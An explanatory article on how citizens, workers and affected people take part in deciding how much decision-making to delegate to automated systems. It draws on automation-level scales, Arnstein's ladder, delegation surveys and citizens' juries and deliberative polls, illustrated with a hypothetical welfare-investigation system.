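# Public and Stakeholder Participation in Deciding How Far to Delegate Decisions to Automated Systems

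## What is delegated, what is disclosed and what participation means

Governments and companies use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a visit from an inspector. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people or produces a score or recommendation that influences one. Participation means that citizens, customers, workers and the people the system is used to assess take part in decisions about it that they would not normally make. The methods range from opinion surveys to boards with the legal power to reject a system.

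In a hypothetical city, 5,000 people apply for welfare benefits each year, and the benefits office has enough investigators to look closely at 500 applications. Most applications are plainly in order, but some contain gaps or contradictions. An investigation that uncovers an unlawful claim saves public money and may spare the applicant a later debt, while one that finds nothing puts someone already short of money through weeks of questions. Caseworkers currently choose the 500, but the city is considering software that would learn from past investigations and label each new application "investigate" or "do not investigate". Amsterdam tried a similar system on live applications in 2023 and, according to the Pulitzer Center, found that it was still not fair and effective.

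Affected people are those the system makes decisions about, whether or not they use it. Here they are the applicants, who never use the software themselves; caseworkers use it. "Stakeholders" includes everyone with an interest in the system: applicants, caseworkers, investigators, taxpayers and the city as operator. These groups want different things from the system. For example, a label that saves a caseworker ten minutes can delay an applicant by a month.

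### Degrees of delegation

Engineers graded the division of labour between people and computers decades before cities bought software for welfare offices. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how operators remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten-level scale runs from the human doing the whole job to the computer doing it all. At levels in between, the computer acts only if the operator approves, or acts unless the operator vetoes.

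A single number does not show which parts of a decision are automated, however. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the welfare office, software might fetch every applicant's address and income records unaided, compute a score from them, leave the choice of whom to investigate to a caseworker, and play no part in the investigation. Two cities could both describe their systems as advisory even if one had automated everything except the final approval. The paper recommends choosing a level mainly by its effect on human performance, since automation changes the work people still do as well as replacing some of it. A caseworker who now checks labels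 instead of reading applications, for example, may do the new job less well. Participation adds a separate consideration, which is what applicants would accept.

For the choice of whom to investigate, five degrees of delegation are enough.

| Degree of delegation | What the software does | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| No system | Nothing | Caseworkers read the applications and choose |
| Advice | Labels each application | A caseworker reads the label and the file, then chooses |
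| Action after approval | Prepares an order to investigate | Nothing happens until a caseworker signs the order |
| Action with a chance to override | Opens an investigation after two days | A caseworker can cancel it within the two days |
| Action without review | Opens an investigation at once | Investigators find the file in their queue |

If a busy caseworker does nothing, the investigation goes ahead under override but not under approval, though a city could truthfully say of either that a person oversees the system. The degree of delegation in practice can also differ from the degree on paper. If a caseworker has a hundred orders to sign before lunch and signs them all, the office nominally requires approval, but the system is acting almost without review. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much, also weakens review.

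Similar scales now exist for AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. This matters for participation because citizens would have nothing to decide if the degree of delegation depended only on capability. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

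However, the roles in this scheme all belong to the user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services. In the welfare office, the user is the city. The applicant has no role at any of the five levels and could not tell from the letter whether a caseworker had approved the investigation or only watched it start.

### Three questions for participants

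The city can ask people whether to use a system, how much to delegate to it, and what it must disclose. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a survey of participatory AI projects, describes a similar demand for a say in "whether, how, and under what conditions" public bodies use such systems.

A consultation can easily ask one of these questions and report the responses as answers to another. Suppose the city's questionnaire offers advice, approval and override, but no option for "no system". Every completed form will then count as support for some kind of software, even if the respondent wanted none. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reports that critics use the term "pseudo-participation" for processes in which people only select or evaluate options that others have already fixed. The opposite error is to treat residents' agreement that the office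 may use software as agreement that the software may act without review. Some residents may have agreed only because they assumed that a caseworker would read each file.

Disclosure includes both transparency and explainability, which people often confuse. Transparency means disclosing that a system exists, what it is for, what data it uses and how it performs. Explainability means being able to give a person understandable reasons for a particular output. In the Netherlands, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry provides transparency about a welfare system by letting anyone look up its purpose, the sources of its data and the three stages of staff work between the label and the final decision. Mushkani notes that the British template for such records also covers purpose, data, oversight and impact.

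None of that tells a particular applicant why the office picked her file. If the software combines fifteen pieces of data in a way nobody can explain, the city can publish a full description of it and still owe her an answer. Conversely, she might receive a clear letter stating that her declared savings do not match last year's, while nobody outside the office knows that software selected her file or how often its selections are wrong. She can use the letter to contest a mistake in her own case, but a councillor who wants to know whether the office investigates one neighbourhood twice as often as another needs published figures.

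### Who takes part, when, and with what authority

Archon Fung, a political scientist, classifies participation by who takes part, how they deliberate and what authority they hold. For software, a useful fourth criterion is the stage at which they take part.

Who takes part can largely determine the result. Theorists of deliberation favour a random sample that reflects the range of views in the population. Participatory designers, as Delgado and colleagues explain, instead seek out the people a design will affect, often those with the least power. If 3 per cent of the city's residents receive benefits, a random group of thirty will contain about one recipient. Thirty former applicants would know far more about what an investigation is like, but could not claim to speak for the city.

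The timing of participation limits what participants can change. Before the city signs a contract, they can tell it not to, but once the software is running they can usually ask only for adjustments. Evidence on when participation happens is mixed. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), citing work by Delgado's group, reports that most efforts come late, after developers have made the core decisions. In Mushkani's collection of 131 projects, participation is most common in defining the problem, evaluation and governance, and less common in building or training the model. But Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. This excludes the weakest cases, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how common early participation is overall.

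Authority may be advisory, in which case the operator can set the input aside, or binding, in which case the input limits what the operator may lawfully do. The best-known account of the degrees between having no say and having control is Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and wrote in some anger about what officials there and elsewhere passed off as participation. Her ladder has eight rungs:

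- Manipulation and therapy are "non-participation": officials set out to educate or cure the participants.
- Informing, consultation and placation are "tokenism": people hear and are heard, or even sit on a committee, and officials keep the right to decide.
- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control are degrees of citizen power, from negotiating with officials to running the programme.

Surveys and public hearings are on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, consultation. She criticized them for their lack of force and because participants may not know their options. Survey after survey had found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of these women did not know what else they could ask for and assumed that a small request was most likely to succeed. Arnstein suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was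 possible.

Participation on a low rung of Arnstein's ladder can still change a plan, as one of her own examples shows. Planners in Denver believed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. Residents replied that these shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and were often the only people nearby who did. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood instead. This was only consultation, so the residents had no assurance beforehand that their views would change the plan. Arnstein also conceded that the ladder is a simplification, since neither officials nor citizens form a single bloc and the real world might have 150 rungs with blurred edges.

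Participatory AI research rates poorly on the ladder. Elmqvist and co-authors cite a 2023 finding by Corbett and others that most of this research informs or consults people and seldom shares control with them. Delgado's group reached much the same conclusion after reviewing 80 papers whose authors called their approach participatory and interviewing 12 of those authors. Many of the interviewees had hoped to give participants more power but ran short of time or money.

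Participatory design began near the top of the ladder. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved at its annual meeting to examine computers from the workers' side. The resulting project ran from January 1971 to 1973 and produced technology agreements, textbooks and training courses (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994, *User Participation*). The computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the union on a national agreement that set out unions' rights to take part in decisions about both the design and the deployment of new technology (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996, *Participatory Design*). Swedish and Danish projects followed. In one of them, UTOPIA (1981–84), newspaper graphics workers found formal system descriptions too abstract, so the researchers built mock-ups, with paper boxes for the mouse and the laser printer, and the workers used these to show how they did their jobs.

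Much of today's co-design, in which people help shape a system or its rules rather than only comment on a finished proposal, still uses mock-ups but no longer produces work agreements. Delgado's group says it typically lacks the explicitly political side of participatory design. The Scandinavian projects could also overlook affected workers. UTOPIA served one union, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little sign that its work agreements took account of the women who typed up journalists' copy, whose jobs were also at stake.

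### Three tests of a match with public values

People support participation for two kinds of reason. Some hold that those who live with a system have a right to a say in it, whatever difference the say makes. Others expect better results, and "better", as Delgado and co-authors point out, may mean closer to what stakeholders value or merely more profit and legitimacy for the designers. The claim about values is open to evidence once someone states whose values count and how to measure the fit. Three tests are possible:

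- **The request test:** does the system do what the participants asked? An auditor can compare their requests with the system's behaviour.
- **The outcome test:** do the participants judge its results to be better? Someone has to show them the results, next to those of the old practice or of a rival design.
- **The population test:** does its behaviour fit what the wider population wants? This takes a representative sample of people who had no part in the process.

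In the welfare office example, when caseworkers chose the 500 investigations, 200 uncovered an unlawful claim and 300 were needless. The city brings together twenty former applicants, who ask that the software ignore applicants' neighbourhoods and that a caseworker approve every investigation. The city does both. A year later, 160 investigations have uncovered an unlawful claim and 340 were needless. The system passes the request test but fails the outcome test, because the same twenty people, shown the figures, think the old way was better. Their requests were not foolish, but they could only say which data seemed unfair to them, not what the software would do without those data.

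Suppose that the city had kept neighbourhood in the model without saying so, and that needless investigations had fallen to 240 with no district worse off than before. Judging by results alone, the twenty would prefer this system to the caseworkers, so it passes the outcome test. It still fails the request test, and they would have good reason to be angry at the city for concealing what it did.

A third design meets both requests and opens only 300 investigations, of which 180 uncover an unlawful claim and 120 are needless. The former applicants got what they asked for and like the result. Then a survey finds that most residents want the office to catch at least as many unlawful claims as before, even if more honest applicants face questions. The office used to catch 200, so the design fails the population test. Better measurement might narrow the gap between residents' and applicants' views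 a little, since residents who learned what an investigation involves could change their minds, much as Arnstein's mothers might have if they had known about the health insurance. It might also make no difference, because residents pay for the unlawful claims while applicants go through the investigations.

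## Surveys that ask how much of each task to hand over

The simplest way to find out how much people would delegate is to ask them about one task at a time. Researchers describe each task in a sentence or two and offer a scale from no automation to full automation. They also ask what people think of the task, such as whether they enjoy it or fear mistakes, and then test which opinions correlate with wanting to delegate more. A city could ask residents in the same way how far software should go in choosing which welfare applicants to investigate.

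Surveys are also the obvious tool for the population test, but the best-known surveys on delegation have mostly used paid volunteers from recruitment websites instead of representative samples.

### Four possible reasons

Lubars and Tan (2019) used an early version of the method in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*. They gathered 389 tasks from AI conference papers, job descriptions, news coverage and daily life, then cut the list to 100. It included brushing your teeth, diagnosing cancer, choosing which applicants get a bank loan and judging the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. The scale had four degrees: the person works alone, the person leads and the AI helps, the AI leads and asks the person for suggestions or confirmation, or the AI does everything.

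Lubars and Tan expected four factors to explain the answers:

- Motivation is how much people enjoy the task, want to master it and value the result.
- Difficulty is the effort, training, creativity and social skill the task takes, and how far people doubt that a human can do it.
- Risk is how unpredictable the task is, how much harm a failure would do and whether someone must answer for it.
- Trust is whether people believe the AI can do the task and will act in their interests, and whether they need to understand its reasons.

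Respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement about each component. Half of them pictured doing the task themselves, while the other half pictured asking a qualified person to do it and skipped the questions on motivation.

The researchers collected 1,000 responses on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with five for each task in each version, and kept 992. About 8 per cent chose full automation, 18 per cent chose no AI and the rest chose to share the work, most often with the person in the lead. No task's average response was full automation.

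Trust had the strongest link to delegation. Belief in the AI's ability had a correlation of 0.52 with how much people chose to delegate when they pictured themselves doing the task, and 0.59 when they pictured a qualified person doing it. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in answers. Respondents trusted an AI almost as much to read their child a bedtime story as to schedule a business meeting, but they were far less willing to hand over the story. People delegated less if they thought a task took social skill or creativity. Motivation, risk and the need for an explanation showed no reliable link to delegation once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they had run.

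The questions came in a fixed order, with the delegation question last. The two researchers acknowledged that this probably led people to weigh considerations they would otherwise have ignored. It may also have inflated the main result, since the three statements about trust came immediately before the delegation question, and trust was supposed to explain the answers to it. Because each person rated only one task, it was also impossible to tell whether a respondent liked automation in general or thought it suited that task.

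### What workers would hand to AI agents

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) asked workers about tasks they do for a living, whereas most people on Mechanical Turk have never diagnosed cancer or approved a loan. The Stanford team started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks, and kept those that workers can do on a computer and perform at least monthly. Between January and May 2025, it recruited US workers through LinkedIn, the freelancing site Upwork and Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. The final database covers 1,500 workers and 844 tasks across 104 occupations.

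Workers first spoke their answers to five open questions about their jobs. They then rated only tasks they had done before. For each task, they rated how much they enjoyed it and how worried they would be about being replaced, then how much they would want an AI to take it over, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The team fixed this order so that people would think about what they might lose before answering the last question.

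A second question placed each task on the Human Agency Scale, which grades how much human involvement a task needs when an agent works on it:

- H1: the agent handles the task alone.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to perform at its best.
- H3: human and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
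- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks on what agents could already do and how much human involvement each task required. At least two experts rated each task.

Workers' average wish for automation was above the midpoint on 46 per cent of tasks. Only 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6 per cent averaged 2 or lower. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69 per cent of the favourable or neutral answers, was to free time for higher-value work. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation might put them out of work, though both correlations were weak. In arts, design and media, only 17 per cent of tasks had an average above the midpoint.

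Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than experts for 47.5 per cent of tasks, the same level for 27 per cent, and a lower level for the remaining quarter. Workers' choices were two levels above the experts' for 16.4 per cent of tasks, according to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*.

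Shao and colleagues interpret the gap as a preference for more human agency than the technology requires. But they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so the answers are predictions about what works. A worker who would gladly give up a task but expects the agent to do it badly would choose a high level of human agency. Some of the gap may therefore be a disagreement between workers, who know the task, and experts, who know the software, about how good agents are.

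The study also sorts tasks into four zones by combining workers' wishes with experts' ratings of what agents can do. Tasks within agents' capabilities are in the "green light" zone if workers want them automated and the "red light" zone if they do not. Tasks beyond current agents are research opportunities if workers want them automated and low priorities if they do not. The team used a language model to match companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to these tasks, and 41 per cent of the matches were in the red-light and low-priority zones. The paper calls this a critical mismatch. However, those two zones contain 44 per cent of all the tasks, so investors who ignored workers' wishes would have produced a similar figure. Investors therefore appear indifferent to workers' wishes rather than inclined to fund automation that workers reject.

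Eleven of the workers were interviewers who determine eligibility for government programmes, a job close to that of the caseworkers in the welfare office. The study did not survey applicants. This omission matters most when a task that workers find tedious is someone else's main contact with a decision. Writing to people about licensing decisions or how to appeal, with an average of 4.25, was among the twenty tasks that workers most wanted to automate. A compliance officer who writes these letters and a shopkeeper who has just lost a licence could easily disagree about whether software should write them.

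### Disagreement behind the averages

Workers in the same job disagree too, so an average like 4.25 is less informative than it looks. Lubars and Tan measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. It was 0.17 when respondents pictured a qualified person doing the task and only 0.06 when they pictured themselves. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner were among the most divisive tasks. Small differences between tasks also mean little, because each task had only five answers. Diagnosing flu scored 2.4 and diagnosing cancer 2.0, a gap that would disappear if two people each changed their answer by one step.

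Workers with experience of the same task still disagreed about whether they wanted it automated. After allowing for workers' age, income, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, Shao and colleagues found that differences between tasks accounted for about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in the wish for automation. Almost all the rest came from workers rating the same task differently. Each task had, on average, no more than about eight ratings. Based on the paper's variance figures, an average of eight ratings has a standard error of about 0.4 points, while the true averages of different tasks typically differ from the overall mean by only about 0.26 points. The ranking of individual tasks therefore depends more on who happened to rate them than on differences between the tasks.

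The team repeated the analysis on 238 tasks, chosen because workers agreed about them and because their average ratings were far from the mean. The share explained by the task rose to 40 per cent, but selecting tasks this way would raise the share even if the ratings were random. The proportions in the four zones barely changed, so the broad distribution is somewhat more reliable than any list of tasks to automate first.

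For an employer, the spread of answers can matter more than the average. An average of 3 could come from a workforce content with partial automation or from one split between people who want to hand over everything and people who want to hand over nothing. Automating half of the task would please the first workforce but almost nobody in the second, where it would be better to let each worker choose.

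### Tedious tasks and familiar tools

The Stanford project's website mentions no second wave of the survey, but other researchers have reused its questions. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) put them to 202 US workers, who rated 171 tasks. The researchers also asked whether each task felt pointless, whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing it, and whether it existed only for bureaucracy or appearances. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived pointlessness was associated with a 0.39-point increase in desire for automation on the five-point scale. Workers also thought the more pointless tasks needed less human collaboration. Ghia and colleagues treat answers to the collaboration question as a measure of feasibility, whereas the Stanford study treated them as a measure of what workers wanted.

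Processing loan applications was one of the tasks that felt pointless, though people waiting for a loan would probably disagree. The paper acknowledges that a task can feel meaningless to the person who does it and still serve compliance or accountability.

AI agents may not take over the tasks that workers most want to give up. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey with the same numbers of workers and tasks, found that workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom. The 197 developers it also surveyed favoured polite, strict and imaginative AI systems for these tasks, while the workers wanted straightforward, tolerant and practical ones.

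The newest evidence on tasks outside work comes from *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one task from every area, so the researchers could compare a person's answers across tasks, which Lubars and Tan could not do. People wanted the most automation in travel and communication and the least in mental health and emotional support. In 15 per cent of answers, people chose to hand over the entire task, and in 16 per cent they chose to hand over none of it.

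Trust was again the strongest correlate. Each additional point of trust in the agent was associated with wanting about half a point more automation on a five-point scale. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted more of it automated. Privacy worries differed greatly between areas but did not predict how much automation people wanted once the model included the other factors. The sample leaned towards enthusiasts, since everyone had used AI and 62 per cent viewed it positively.

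### Agents that ask first

In the sixth round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public input on AI, asked people how much of a task they would hand over to an AI agent. This is a separate question from whether the agent may act before they approve. The organisation recruits about 1,000 people for each round through Prolific. According to its *Global Dialogues* page, sessions last 15 to 60 minutes and include discussion on Remesh, an online platform. The organisation designed the sixth round with a forum on AI agents. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* lists Meta, Microsoft and PayPal among the forum's conveners.

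The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, about eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask permission before acting, even if this made them slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94 per cent wanted a person to step in when it made an error. Three-quarters considered automatic refunds for financial mistakes very important. Yet 38 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The organisation interprets this more as low confidence in institutions than as a wish to be governed by machines.

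The 94 per cent figure covers only daily work users, and it concerns help after an error, so it does not show that people want to approve every action beforehand. The question about permission at least mentioned a drawback, slower performance. The published results mention no drawback to the human backup, and few people would refuse backup that had none. Conjoint experiments, like those run in Germany, make people weigh such trade-offs by having them choose between systems that differ in several features at once.

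Asking directly about a safeguard also makes people more likely to mention it. Wheeler and colleagues let respondents who wanted at least some automation describe in their own words how the AI should do the task. In two-thirds of the usable answers, respondents asked for help or collaboration, but in only 9 per cent did they explicitly reserve review, approval or the final decision for a person. One of these respondents wanted an agent to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Many of the others might have ticked such a safeguard if a form had listed it.

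The organisation's descriptions of who took part differ. The Collective Intelligence Project told a reader who asked about methods that it used a "stratified representative sample" of 1,000 people from around 70 countries. Evan Hadfield, who works there, reports in *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) that the sixth round had 1,037 people from about 60 countries, and calls the method online purposive sampling, meaning that the organisers chose whom to recruit instead of drawing people at random.

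His index compares each group's share of the sample with its share of the world's population, and a perfect match scores 1. The sixth round scored above 0.99 on gender but only 0.34 on country, gender and age combined, so about two-thirds of the sample would have to come from different groups to match the world. No sample of 1,000 could score much above 0.79 on that measure. If analysts reweighted the answers to correct the imbalance, the 1,037 responses would be about as precise as 202 from a random sample.

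If the sample of 202 were random, the "eight in ten" would mean between 75 and 85 per cent, still a large majority. A more serious problem is that reweighting cannot make rural people who take online surveys resemble those who do not. Hadfield finds rural residents severely underrepresented across the rounds, and in the sixth round 38 per cent of them used AI daily, against 53 per cent of urban residents. The result is good evidence about people already online and willing to discuss AI, but weaker evidence about everyone else, including many who would deal with an agent only because a bank or government office had started using one.

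### Answers about imagined systems

Few delegation surveys can detect the fatigue that comes from approving request after request, because they record what people expect to want. A respondent who wants an agent always to ask first has probably not spent a month answering its requests. A caseworker who must approve every order may have to sign a hundred in a morning. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) similarly argues that studies of workplace preferences cover what workers want AI to do but not what happens once they have to work with it.

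Shao and colleagues at Stanford compared workers' wishes for automation with actual use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of Claude's use in December 2024 and January 2025. The team concludes that usage lags behind need. But these occupations may also be small, or workers who say they want a task automated may not bother to automate it when they can.

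People's wishes also change as the technology does. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cites longitudinal research in which people became more willing to delegate as AI improved. In the survey by Wheeler's group, past use was linked to wanting automation, which is consistent with this, but people who like automation may have tried it sooner. The rise from 8 per cent choosing full automation in 2019 to 15 per cent in 2026 does not establish a trend, because the two surveys used different tasks, scales and samples. The experts' ratings in the Stanford study go out of date even faster. Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so tasks that were beyond them then may now be in the green-light or red-light zone, even if workers' wishes have not changed.

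Respondents also have to guess how well the imagined system works. Lubars and Tan told theirs only that an AI agent was a computer, machine, robot or other form of automation, and did not mention its accuracy, its cost or who had built it. One person might have pictured a clumsy chatbot and another a nearly faultless machine, and their different answers would look like a difference in values. In the welfare office, a resident might reject any software until she learned that 300 of the caseworkers' 500 investigations had been needless. She might then accept advice from software that did better, or decide that the office should investigate fewer people. A survey could give her those figures in a sentence, but she could not question the caseworkers about them, as participants in a deliberative poll can question experts before they answer again.

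## Citizens and customers deliberating on when automation is acceptable

Citizens' juries and deliberative polls give people information, time and access to experts before they answer. In a citizens' jury, a small group that roughly mirrors the population hears evidence for several days, then gives a joint answer to a set question, with reasons. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample privately answers the same survey before and after briefing and discussion, so that researchers can measure how far the answers moved. They usually compare the results with a control group that gets neither briefing nor discussion.

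AI companies have paid for several of the best-documented public deliberations on automation, including a series of polls for Meta and a British jury funded by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Few of these would have happened without that money, but it is also critics' main reason for doubting the results.

### How the two methods work

Organisers can recruit participants by lot, sending invitations to randomly chosen addresses, or by quota, asking a recruitment company to find set numbers of people by sex, age and other characteristics. A lottery gives everyone on the list a chance of an invitation, but many people decline, and those who accept tend to have more time or more interest in the subject. Quotas guarantee a balance only on the characteristics the organisers chose. A group could match the country on age and sex and still include nobody who distrusts computers, so some organisers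 also set quotas for attitudes.

The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* (2019), a report and toolkit from a British charity, describes the usual form of a jury. Between 12 and 24 people meet for two to seven days. An advisory group oversees the choice of witnesses, so that a sponsor cannot call only its supporters. The jurors question the witnesses, discuss the evidence with the help of an independent facilitator and agree on recommendations. Organisers pay them for their time. The institutions with power over the matter then normally respond publicly.

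A deliberative poll follows a different sequence, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) sets out in its report on a poll about AI glasses:

1. The participants and a control group answer the same survey.
2. Participants receive a briefing that gives arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee has checked it for balance.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions for a panel of competing experts. Small-group and expert sessions alternate.
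4. Both groups answer the survey again.

Participants don't have to agree, because the result is the second survey and not a verdict. In Stanford's online version, software moderates the discussion. It manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet people to talk, intervenes if someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda.

The control group is there because opinions can change without any deliberation. Researchers estimate the effect of the event by subtracting one change from another:

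effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

Suppose the city holds a deliberative poll on its welfare software. Support for requiring a caseworker's approval rises from 55 to 70 per cent among participants. It also rises in the control group, from 54 to 59 per cent, perhaps because a newspaper has just reported a needless investigation. The estimated effect of the poll is therefore 15 − 5 = 10 points, rather than the 15 the city would have estimated from participants alone.

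The subtraction works only if the participants would have changed as much as the control group without attending. It also measures only the effect of the event as a whole. If opinion moves by 10 points, comparing the two groups cannot show whether the briefing, the experts or the other participants caused the change.

### What the RSA's jurors asked for

The RSA's jury met on four days between May and October 2018 to answer "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" Between 25 and 29 people from England and Wales took part, and 24 expert witnesses spoke to them. A market research company recruited jurors who broadly reflected the population in gender, age and social background, with roughly equal numbers feeling positive, neutral and negative about technology. DeepMind commissioned and paid for the jury but, according to the RSA, had no part in designing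 or running it.

The jurors examined three fields in detail.

| Field | Systems discussed | Jurors' reaction | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Software that marks tumours on scans or predicts who will benefit from a treatment | Broad support | Staff keep control; auditors check training data and results; the health service discloses any groups for whom predictions are less accurate; a person capable of empathy delivers serious decisions |
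| Recruitment | Software that shortlists applicants or scores video interviews | Divided | Applicants learn the criteria and get specific feedback; an outside body sets rules and checks compliance; applicants can appeal |
| Policing | A score for the risk of reoffending; facial recognition | Wary, above all of facial recognition | The score informs an officer, who decides; auditors check accuracy; a person hears appeals; someone examines the effects on different groups |

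Jurors set some conditions for every case. They wanted a trained professional to make the decision, using the system's prediction but free to weigh other factors. They asked for independent audits, a legal right to an explanation and a right of appeal. They also wanted operators to collect no more data than they need, and safeguards to be stricter where a mistake would do more harm.

Most of the systems jurors heard about advise a professional, so the degree of delegation varied little between fields. Acceptance depended much more on who operated the system. Jurors trusted the National Health Service and its regulators and knew that it was short of money. Many thought the police were institutionally racist and expected facial recognition to make that worse. One juror said, "It's not the system that's biased, it's the people operating the system." A survey question about "AI for identifying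 people" that doesn't name the operator would miss most of this.

The stakes also affected jurors' views. They liked software that helps a specialist find a tumour, since every patient stands to gain from it. They were more uneasy about software that predicts whether a patient would benefit from a treatment, because some patients would then go without. In that case, they wanted to know how to challenge the decision, what policy it followed and what alternatives remained.

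Witnesses could also point out consequences that jurors had not considered. Several jurors liked the idea of software deciding pay rises and promotions, and one preferred it to her manager, whom she suspected of discriminating against her because of her age. The employment lawyer giving evidence replied that a system able to identify whom to promote could also identify whom to dismiss. He, in turn, found the jurors' discussion of work far more emotional than he had expected.

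For policing, two witnesses presented a tool that Durham's police force uses to sort arrested people into three groups by their risk of reoffending. It uses 34 pieces of information, mostly about past offences. Custody officers consider the result when they choose people for a four-month programme that lets participants avoid a criminal conviction. Jurors questioned the tool's 62 per cent accuracy and its use of postcodes, but they were still slightly more open to it than to facial recognition. The RSA suggests this may be because the tool could keep people out of court.

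The RSA did not measure jurors' support before and after they deliberated and had no control group, so its results cannot show whether deliberation turned opponents into conditional supporters. In a YouGov survey that the RSA commissioned in April 2018, 60 per cent of 2,074 British adults opposed automated decision systems in recruitment and criminal justice, whereas the jury produced a list of conditions for using them. These results are hard to compare because the two groups answered different questions. Survey respondents could oppose the systems outright, while jurors spent four days on a question that invited conditions, even though it included the words "if any".

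The organisers also influenced the discussion by steering it away from jobs. Many jurors worried throughout that machines would take people's jobs. The RSA treated this as a distraction, and facilitators used the jury's question, displayed on the wall, to bring the conversation back. The RSA reports that some jurors needed constant reassurance that the systems were support tools. In the full list of conditions, jurors still ask for policies against unemployment caused by automation. The RSA condensed this list into seven conditions for institutions to use, which include anonymising data but omit the concern about jobs and the condition that systems should only predict. An organisation that read only the short list would not learn that the jurors wanted people to make the decisions.

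The RSA summarised each session, read the summary back to the jurors for correction at the next one, and wrote the final report from these summaries. It acknowledges that this gave its staff a role in the result and suggests that future juries might keep their own records.

A jury resembling the whole country would include few of the people the police stop most often, so the RSA also ran two workshops with more than 20 young people from ethnic minorities, most of them men. They described being searched in places where there was no knife or gang crime. When they discussed whether 70 per cent accuracy would be good enough for facial recognition, one said that this was easy to accept for someone the police would never stop. Others thought that a perfectly accurate system might be fairer than officers' judgement, because it would screen everyone. The jurors and the workshop participants were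 similarly suspicious of the police, though for different reasons, but only the workshop participants could describe what a false match would mean to the person stopped.

There is little evidence that the jury influenced any institution. Its last session, in October 2018, was meant to let jurors hear how institutions responded to their conclusions. The RSA's report, published a year later, names no company or public body that adopted the jurors' conditions and mentions no promise by DeepMind to adopt them. The closest thing to a result was a planned follow-up project with NHS England on how health services could meet the conditions. The RSA had more to show for an earlier project, its Citizens' Economic Council, after which the Bank of England decided to set up citizens' panels in each of its 12 regions.

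### A poll on a law that never took effect

In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, "consequential decisions", such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies using such systems would have had to assess their impact, manage the risk of discrimination and explain decisions to the people concerned. In October 2025, before the law was due to take effect, Stanford held a deliberative poll on the law's proposals, whose results could reach legislators while they were still deciding. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in work, health care and housing, the rights of consumers and the legal duties of companies that build or use predictive systems.

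Fifty-two people can hold a good discussion, but they give only a rough picture of a state. For a simple random sample, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 52, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 52), or about 0.136, which is roughly 14 percentage points. If half of the Colorado participants supported a rule, support among similarly briefed Coloradans could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample, halving it takes four times as many people. The national sample, almost four times as large, has a margin of about 7 points.

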